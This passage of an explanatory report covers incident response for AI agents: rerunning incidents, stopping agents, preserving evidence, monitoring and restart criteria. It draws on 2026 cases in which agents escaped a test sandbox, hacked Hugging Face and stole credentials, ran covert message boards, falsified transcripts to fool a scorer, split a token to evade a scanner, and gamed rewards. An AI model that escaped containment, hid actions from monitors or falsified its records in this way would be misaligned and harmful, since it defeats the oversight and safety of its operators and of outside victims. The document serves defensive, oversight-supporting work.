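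Operators can make reruns more realistic by saving a snapshot of the agent's sandbox at the time of the pause. Investigators can then rerun the agent with the original files and programs, so a simulator has to generate only the replies from outside the sandbox. A real environment also has fewer odd details that might reveal to the model that it is being tested. This is safe only if the agent cannot reach anything outside the sandbox, since it might repeat the attack.

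Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. In July, Mythos 5 said this about real people. OpenAI also found that its models reason about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though the work there was real.

### Rare behaviour and the number of reruns

AISI's task was easier than many investigations will be, because the behaviour was common from the chosen starting point. Suppose the invoice agent pays into a wrong account in only 1% of cases like this one. In 25 reruns, investigators would have about a 22% chance of seeing a wrong payment at least once, so they would probably see nothing unusual and might wrongly clear the agent. They would need about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing one. To show that a change halves the rate to 0.5%, they would need nearly 5,000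 runs with the change and as many without it.

Reproducing an error that occurs once in 10,000 payments takes about 30,000 ordinary reruns. Exact replay is most useful for such rare errors because it reproduces them on the first attempt. An operator who runs an agent on a very large number of tasks therefore has more reason to accept the slower kernels and keep the seeds.

Investigators can also learn more from statistical replay by starting from several points in the same run. Suppose they have a checkpoint from every step of the invoice agent's work and run it 50 times from each. It pays into the wrong account in one or two of the 50 runs from each of the first five steps, but in 45 from the sixth step on. The agent read an email from the supplier in the sixth step, so investigators would examine that email first. They can then remove it from the record and run the agent again. This is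 the same kind of comparison that AISI made, but with much less guessing about what to change.

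## Stopping agents and keeping the evidence: OpenAI in July 2026

AISI could rerun its incident because it still had access to the model and a usable record of the run. In the same month, OpenAI had to stop and explain a much larger incident. While it was testing the hacking skills of two models, agents running on them escaped from their isolated test environment. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and some private data.

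OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes how the company stopped the agents and what evidence it kept. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

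### From the alert to the last copy

On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual account activity on Artifactory, the server from which the test agents installed software. OpenAI traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking. The company stopped the test first and the model later.

| Time (UTC) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | Received the alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs |
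| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and cut network access |
| By 23 July | Reported all work with the research model's family shut down, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found one more checkpoint from the same family and shut it down |

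Agents did serious damage to OpenAI's own systems in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs. Starting at 14:43, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, then took control of a server and created an administrator account. Some of the secrets belonged to the monitoring tool that had sent the alert.

OpenAI kept deciding to stop more during the ten days from the alert to the last checkpoint, so that period doesn't measure how quickly its controls worked. On 19 July the trouble seemed to come from one test. The next day OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face and began to suspect the model itself.

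But OpenAI also seems to have had trouble finding everything it wanted to stop. The evidence suggests that it lacked a complete list of running copies or a single switch for them, though OpenAI doesn't say so. The last checkpoint turned up six days after OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down. The report also describes tools still under development to find and halt tests across the company by workload, agent or type of test. It doesn't explain what was left to stop on 25 July if all the work had ended by the 23rd.

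### Finding every copy

Blocking ExploitGym stops only the copies of a model that are taking that test. Other copies may be in training, taking other tests or answering researchers' questions. Developers also save the model's weights at intervals during training (these saved versions are called checkpoints too) and may use them as the starting point for other models.

A company can keep a register of every copy its staff start, but the register will miss any copy started in an unusual way, so it's worth comparing it with a list of what each GPU is actually running. The checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July had little traffic, so a search for busy services could easily have missed it. Its weights would still have taken up as much GPU memory as those of a busy copy. A model with 140 GB of weights, like the one in the earlier example, fills most of two 80 GB GPUs even when it receives no requests.

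The operator could also make copies stop by themselves, using leases like those Amazon's cloud service holds on its machines. Every server would have to renew its permission to run the model, say once an hour. To stop the model, the operator would refuse all renewals, and even copies nobody knew about would halt within the hour. However, a fault in the permission service could halt every model in the company.

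### Locking the weights

OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed them from their usual locations and began changing the encryption keys. Locking weights this way prevents new copies of the model from starting, but a server that has already loaded them can keep running without the files, so the operator also has to stop the running copies.

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. Locking a model this way is better than deleting it, because investigators may need it later. But METR could not query the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody could rerun the incident as AISI did with Mythos 5.

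This was a sensible precaution in the first days, when OpenAI didn't know how far the agents had got. Later, since reruns like AISI's require little more than an exchange of text, OpenAI could have run one copy on an isolated machine, with no tools or network, and let investigators exchange text with it.

### What earlier agents left behind

Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left in other systems, where other agents may find it. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. They left the key material and code for forging credentials in server storage that anyone in the test environment could read. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found this material and used it to make themselves administrators. These agents ran on a different model, so completely stopping the first model on 13 July would not have prevented this.

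Deleting the agents' accounts doesn't solve this problem either, because anyone with the signing key can make new credentials. The operator has to replace the key, and has to quarantine the leftover files as it would a malicious message in an input queue.

Programs that agents leave behind can also run without them. METR found that agents had set up small programs that sent information to other agents after their own runs had ended.

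An earlier clean-up at OpenAI had failed. Since May, agents had been using Artifactory to leave each other messages, and by 4 July they were so active that the server broke down. OpenAI took it offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, and the rebuild also cleared the messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just under 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet through it again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

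The rebuild had not changed the weights of the research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents could use the old message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that this training had rewarded some unauthorised cooperation between agents, which probably made it easier for them to think of a message board again. An operator who cleans up the servers and restarts the same model may therefore bring back the behaviour.

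### Copying before wiping

Machines that an attacker has controlled are also evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives standard advice on handling them in its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006). Investigators should collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear first. On a running computer, they should record the network connections, login sessions and contents of memory before they switch it off and copy the disk.

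They should then hash the original and the copy, check that the hashes match, and work only on the copy. They also need a chain of custody, which is a log of everyone who has held the evidence, when they held it and what they did with it. Without these steps, nobody can rule out that someone changed the evidence during the investigation.

OpenAI describes what it did with each kind of evidence, though not in much detail.

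| Evidence | What OpenAI did with it | Copy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory, 5 July | Took it offline and rebuilt it | Yes, its storage |
| Files that agents had stored in an outside account | Removed them from public view | Yes |
| Messages between agents | Disabled the storage areas | Yes, according to METR, from 20 July |
| Compromised machines | Wiped and reinstalled them | None mentioned |
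| The compromised cluster, its database and its storage | Began a full rebuild | None mentioned |
| The research model's weights | Locked them | Yes |

The outside account shows why copying matters. Agents had taken over a stranger's account on a public storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and kept files there. OpenAI preserved the files and took them offline through what it calls a controlled process. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after discovering the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

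Until then, each company knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. If OpenAI had deleted the files without copying them, the two companies might still have made the connection through the server's name, but probably later.

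OpenAI may well have copied the compromised machines before wiping them. The security company CrowdStrike was helping with the investigation, and a public report doesn't normally list disk images or hashes. The report's timeline records some of the agents' steps on these machines to the minute, so some logs must have survived. But if nobody saved the machines' memory, any program that existed only there is gone.

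Hurrying made sense because agents had administrator access to the cluster and could have got back in through a working machine. But an operator can cut the machine's network connections, freeze it and copy its memory before wiping it. At 1 GB a second, copying 64 GB of memory takes about a minute. The operator can then rebuild on new machines and keep the old disks.

Some evidence is on systems the operator doesn't control. According to OpenAI, the agents also used public services for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots. These services may delete their data on their own schedule, so an operator should ask them early to preserve it. For the invoice agent, this could mean asking the email provider to keep its logs of the messages the agent sent.

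### Records that the agents could change

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not whether the file was genuine before then. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster that stored them. METR saw several agents try to edit or delete entries, and none succeeded. It therefore thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but it can't rule it out.

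A clearer problem is that individual agents worked on ways to falsify their transcripts, because they expected an automatic scorer to read them. Some managed to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In a test that METR quotes, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

METR found such false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%. All were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the scorer, not human investigators. METR also looked for subtler falsification and found none, though successful falsification might leave no trace.

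OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

An operator can guard against both problems by sending logs to append-only storage as the agent works. Hashing each batch on arrival would protect the record starting on the first day of the incident, without waiting for an investigation. To catch false entries, the operator also needs a second record from outside the agent's sandbox, such as the host machine's list of the programs that ran. A mismatch between the two records would reveal the false command, provided that the agent can't also reach the host.

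### What the outside investigators received

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into system factors (such as how developers trained the model), contextual factors (such as a malicious message) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). According to the paper, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while working), system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools to tell these causes apart.

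All three kinds of cause appear in the July incident. Training had rewarded cheating and using tools in unintended ways. The test included tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained.

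This mistake is visible only in the agents' reasoning, and it changes the explanation of the attack. In its first announcement, OpenAI said the models were looking for test solutions at Hugging Face. METR concluded from the reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. An investigator with only a log of commands would probably have accepted the simpler explanation.

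METR and Redwood had unusually good access. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning, a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, and free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report.

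The first two visits were less informative because the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss whatever the searcher hasn't thought of. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied almost 1,200 runs that mentioned the message board's location.

METR then tested whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of that activity. Much of the rest was missing because container resets had erased recent entries. Other investigators could use the same check whenever two separate records cover the same events.

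The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct approximate times. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. A time limit or a technical failure could explain it. An operator can avoid this guesswork by recording the cause of every stop, which takes one line in a log.

The investigation also covered only part of the incident. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week. The investigation did not examine the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt the agents received. METR describes the prompt's main rule, which was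 to use only one particular weakness in the target program.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. METR therefore relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and the agents made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them.

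Hugging Face wanted AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Operators should choose and test a model for analyzing attack logs before they need it.

### How long to keep logs

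The first file that agents are known to have left on OpenAI's Artifactory server dates from 20 April 2026, 90 days before the alert. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the record of how the message board began in May.

Other incidents took longer to find. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had accessed real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some tests that also had internet access. The company noticed these in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth case from January. At least six months had passed, so a company that kept logs for only 180 days might have lost the evidence by then.

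Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and an AI model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Milder incidents may be even easier to miss because nothing breaks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a fee to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact, but it may find more.

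Keeping text for a long time is affordable. A 100,000-token conversation takes up 0.4 MB, so 481 million transcripts of that size would take up about 190 TB, which fits on ten 20 TB hard disks. Copies of sandboxes and their memory are much larger. It therefore seems reasonable to keep text logs for at least a year and to delete sandbox copies after a few weeks unless an investigation has begun. Logs contain personal data and passwords, so keeping them longer requires stricter control over who can read them.

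### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now uses software to monitor the reasoning and actions of models in training and testing, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that an alert is false.

Under the new rule, staff can no longer let a run continue just because they have found the cause of a real alert. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and noticed the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Perhaps the activity seemed less alarming once they knew where it came from. A week later, the agents' activity brought down Artifactory.

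The rule would also have helped on 19 July if staff had known which tests to pause. If they had been paged at 12:03 and paused the tests at 12:33, the agents would have stopped more than two hours before they read the 956 secrets. But the alert concerned unusual account activity, and OpenAI only later connected it to ExploitGym. The rule needs a fallback for when staff don't know what "the relevant activity" is, such as pausing every test that can reach the affected server.

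The delay can also reach an hour, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a detection and then gives them 30 minutes to decide. The July agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if nobody responds to the alert. It eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person, though an automatic pause would preserve more evidence.

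The 30-minute limit applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI is still working out which behaviour counts as most severe. The network scan of 27 June might not have qualified. The rule also doesn't cover restarting. That became a larger question in August, when Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported a broader pause.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

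OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July, nine days before the alert that OpenAI actually received.

The claim is plausible because the monitoring software reads the models' reasoning, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One agent reacted to the message board with "We've found other agents!" More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, so the software would have had many chances to detect this activity before the deadline. OpenAI already had similar monitors for much of its other work but did not run them on these tests.

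However, OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it already understood, after using the investigation's findings to improve their ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. The result may therefore overstate how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar incidents, a question METR's investigation didn't cover. A fairer test would use incidents that the people adjusting the monitors had never seen.

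OpenAI also doesn't report a false alarm rate. METR reports that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000 and the monitors wrongly flagged one in a thousand as severe, staff would have received 30 false pages, each with a 30-minute deadline. People who receive that many may start to dismiss them too quickly.

An earlier alarm would not necessarily have led to an earlier stop, either. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had missed chances to respond before July. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and security staff had investigated two further alerts by 5 July. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant, and the tests resumed two days later. A page on 10 July would have prevented the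 break-in only if the people who received it had treated it differently from the earlier warnings.

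## Restarting after a pause: OpenAI and Anthropic, August to October 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their training and testing after their models had broken into real systems. Each then had to decide what conditions must be met before the work could restart, and who would judge whether they were met. Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. A company restarting an agent in daily use has to make the same decisions.

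### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several stops of different lengths. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code. Staff then reviewed each workload (training runs, tests and other jobs) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

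For two weeks, OpenAI also halted RL training on its latest models intended for release. During that time it attacked and hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. On 18 August its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra, then an unreleased model with strong hacking skills. The Astra workloads could resume once staff had moved them to better-protected environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

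This order makes sense. The restricted route let researchers resume part of their work at little risk, and the individual reviews kept one hard case from delaying the easy ones. The largest run was the most dangerous to restart because it would probably produce the most capable model. OpenAI planned to gather evidence from smaller runs first. Smaller runs can show whether the monitoring works, but they are weaker evidence of how the larger model will behave.

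Some of OpenAI's restart conditions were concrete. Workloads that execute model-written code needed stronger isolation, and the network had to prevent one compromised program from reaching the internet by itself. Every RL run or evaluation with tools needed monitoring if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. For the largest run, however, the condition was "more evidence of alignment", and OpenAI did not specify how much would be enough.

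### The configuration error of 20 September

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists their findings as escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

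One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. Because a fix can sit in the source code for months, anyone who approves a restart should check that it has reached the running system.

The incident exposes a weakness in the August conditions. OpenAI had designed its network controls to withstand a compromised program, but a model doesn't need to compromise anything if somebody has left a route open. The reviewers may have missed the error, or someone may have introduced it after the review. A review can establish only what was true on the day it took place. A condition such as "no internet access" has to stay true for as long as the model runs, so software has to keep checking it.

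OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out its current safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on these safeguards, describes training environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than in July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stopped runs, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order.

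The August safeguards may still have helped. In July, agents had internet access for days and used it to break into another company, whereas the access in September was limited. OpenAI's testing in August was not necessarily careless either, because a larger attack will usually expose flaws that a smaller one missed.

But this makes it hard to know when the testing is finished. Suppose the agents make 300 more attempts to escape after the last fix, and all fail. The true success rate is then probably below 1%. If a model tried to escape in every task of a 30,000-task training run, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 300 escapes. A model in training rarely tries as hard as agents told to escape, so the real number should be far lower. Even so, a test with no escapes is a good reason to restart only if something will stop the run when an escape happens.

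### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three pauses that followed the summer's incidents with Claude models in hacking tests. All three involved models the company had not yet released.

| What Anthropic paused | For how long | What it put in place before restarting | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests by outside partners | Not stated | A commitment by partners to a set of safety practices | Running again |
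| Its own hacking tests | "Briefly" | Real-time blocking, a search of recent transcripts, stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running again |
| Higher-risk RL environments, meaning sets of training tasks and the software that scores them | Several weeks | A version of the blocking software adapted for training | Mostly running; some awaiting manual review or an updated version of the software |

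The blocking software runs at the tool gateway. If it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic adapted the version used in training so that it wouldn't reward models for evading the software. If a model's score fell whenever the software caught it, training could teach the model to avoid being caught.

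Outside partners now have to verify that a test is isolated before every evaluation, a check that might have caught an error like OpenAI's. Anthropic also wants them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, and to confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for answers elsewhere.

The clearest restart condition from either company predates the incidents. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to be certified again before entering another training run. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and put each one back only after fixing it.

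Some flawed environments still got through, and they stayed in training longer than necessary because human reviewers had dismissed certain automatic warnings as false alarms. A strict condition does little good if reviewers can easily waive it. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

### How the two companies decided

| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, August |
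|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research models with code or internet tools; RL training on models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Hacking tests and higher-risk RL environments |
| Stated restart conditions | Isolation and monitoring for each workload; unspecified evidence of alignment for the largest run | No numerical standard; OpenAI fixed the flaws its agents had found | Safeguards for each kind of work; manual review for some environments |
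| Who approved the restart | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| What outsiders examined | The agents' behaviour in July | OpenAI's internal monitoring, earlier in the year | Nothing yet; a METR review was planned |
| When the public heard | In part on 7 August, in full on 18 August | By 29 September, before the restart | 31 August, after most work had resumed |

OpenAI has described in general how it makes such decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. After the July incident, OpenAI announced clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

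OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the documentation, and each should have a veto. The managers in charge of training would also answer for it in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when training resumed three days later.

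Several vetoes are better than one only if the reviewers can notice different things. If each of three reviewers independently has a 60% chance of spotting a serious problem, at least one will spot it 94% of the time. But if all three rely on the same document and it omits an open network route, they may all approve the restart. One reviewer should therefore have evidence from a separate source, such as a network scan.

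Outsiders could check very little. METR and Redwood Research had investigated why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did in July, not whether training was safe to resume. BNN Bloomberg reports that in October the two groups disclosed several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

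Both companies disclosed their summer pauses late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The two-week halt in RL training became public on 18 August, after it had ended. In September, OpenAI announced a pause while it was still in force.

Anthropic's disclosure was more awkward. On 19 August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training "for several weeks" since the incidents, so some of that training was probably still on hold, or had only just resumed, when it took that position. Anthropic told Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic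 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

### Improvised and hard to verify

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions". In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

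*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a more specific complaint about an earlier restart: nobody outside OpenAI knows what standard the company applied. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods because it kept getting around restrictions. In one case, it split a secret access token in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then placed the model in some of the same situations again with new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be "low-severity".

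In one of the missed actions, the model tried to run a command that would have killed every process it was permitted to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it could execute. "Low-severity" fits the result but is a generous description of the attempt. A published standard would settle whether reviewers should judge an action by what it did or by what it could have done.

The post also calls the exit condition in OpenAI's framework circular. At the "Critical" level of risk, development must halt until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this only requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards, and the framework lets OpenAI decide what meets the standard. The condition became relevant in August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed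 on 1 September that it had. Some Astra training continued in the meantime under the new controls. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Both companies reply that coordinated pacing needs more than one company. Anthropic says that it chose safety over speed within its own company, but that preventing a race across the field needs governments and should be verifiable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for laboratories to act collectively, combined with government intervention. OpenAI later proposed shared rules requiring developers to show, at each new level of capability, that their safeguards are adequate. It argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build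 more capable AI* (2026).

Pausing alone does put a company at a competitive disadvantage, so it might not want to pause for long, but that doesn't explain why the restart conditions have to be so vague. Either company could publish its conditions before the next incident and let an outside evaluator confirm that it has met them, without waiting for a law or a rival. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open where the limits should be and how a developer would pass the check.

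### A staged restart for a deployed agent

The companies' experience and ordinary software practice suggest a sequence for restarting an agent in daily use. The steps below are for the invoice agent after an attacker has misled it with a fake invoice.

1. Fix the cause and test the fix. Both companies reported doing this. The operator gives the agent the fake invoice again, along with variations of it, in a copy of the system that can't reach the bank. Like any replay of a model's behaviour, the test needs many repetitions.
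2. Run the agent without real outputs. Software engineers call this shadow mode, and neither company reported using it on live work. The agent receives copies of new invoices and puts its payments in an outbox that nothing ever sends. Staff pay the real invoices and compare the results.
3. Give the agent a small share of the real work, perhaps 5% of invoices. This is also ordinary practice, known as a canary release. OpenAI did something similar when it restored limited access to its long-running model, and when it reopened only a restricted route for executing code.
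4. Widen the share in steps, for example to 20%, 50% and 100%. OpenAI's review of workloads one by one served the same purpose.
5. Decide before the restart what will stop the agent again. OpenAI reported monitors that can pause a session and, later, the automatic stop when a model reaches the internet.

Shadow mode is useful mainly because it provides evidence quickly. As with reruns, the operator needs about 300 invoices to catch an error that affects 1% of them. At 15 invoices an hour, that takes 20 hours in shadow mode, but it would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, with a 5% share of real work. The operator should therefore look for ordinary errors in shadow mode and use the small share of real work to test what shadow mode can't show, such as how the agent handles the bank's replies. The agent also has few clues in shadow mode that its payments aren't real, because it gets the usual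 "payment is waiting" note from the outbox.

Some conditions for stopping again should allow no discretion. A payment to an account that isn't in the supplier records could pause the agent at once, while disagreeing with staff on more than 2% of invoices could send it back to shadow mode.

The standard for restarting should be stricter than the one for stopping. The Alignment Forum post mentions a proposal by the researchers Alaga and Schuett that applies this rule to dangerous capabilities. If the invoice agent stops at an error rate of 2% and may restart at 1.9%, chance alone could soon push the rate back to 2%. Requiring a rate below 0.5% would leave some margin and give the operator a reason to fix the cause instead of waiting for the rate to dip by chance.

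### Which version of the model to restart

Restarting the same model is reasonable if the cause was outside it, such as a configuration error or a token that gave too much access. It can also be reasonable if the operator changes the instructions and software around the model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This change takes very little work, but if agents had attacked in 10% of 30,000 tasks before, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 30 attacks.

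An earlier version is better if the behaviour began at a known point and the earlier version is known to be free of it. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these behaviours, and changed the training environments to prevent them from recurring.

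The changes to the environments were probably essential. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. The model then attacked simulated systems, including those of outsiders, more than it had before this training. If Anthropic had gone back three days and continued with the same environments, the model might well have picked up the habits again.

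Returning to an earlier checkpoint is harder when a behaviour develops gradually. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and probing of restricted systems became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, so there may be no obvious checkpoint from before these behaviours began. Investigators would have to test several checkpoints and choose one by its behaviour. Restoring an earlier version of a deployed agent may also bring back old errors, and that version may misread notes the newer one saved.

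Retraining makes sense if the behaviour is part of how the model works and no earlier version is good enough. OpenAI's long-running model tended to forget instructions during long tasks, so OpenAI trained it further to remember them, which kept its behaviour in line for longer. A retrained model is a new model and should go through every stage of the restart, including the tests that the old one passed.

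Whichever version the operator chooses, other models may have learned from the misbehaving one, because developers use models to generate training data and to score other models' answers. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's guidelines call for training systems in which all such uses are easy to find. A company that can't trace them may unknowingly restart a different model with the same fault.

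## What the law asks for: the EU AI Act and the US AI Kill Switch Act

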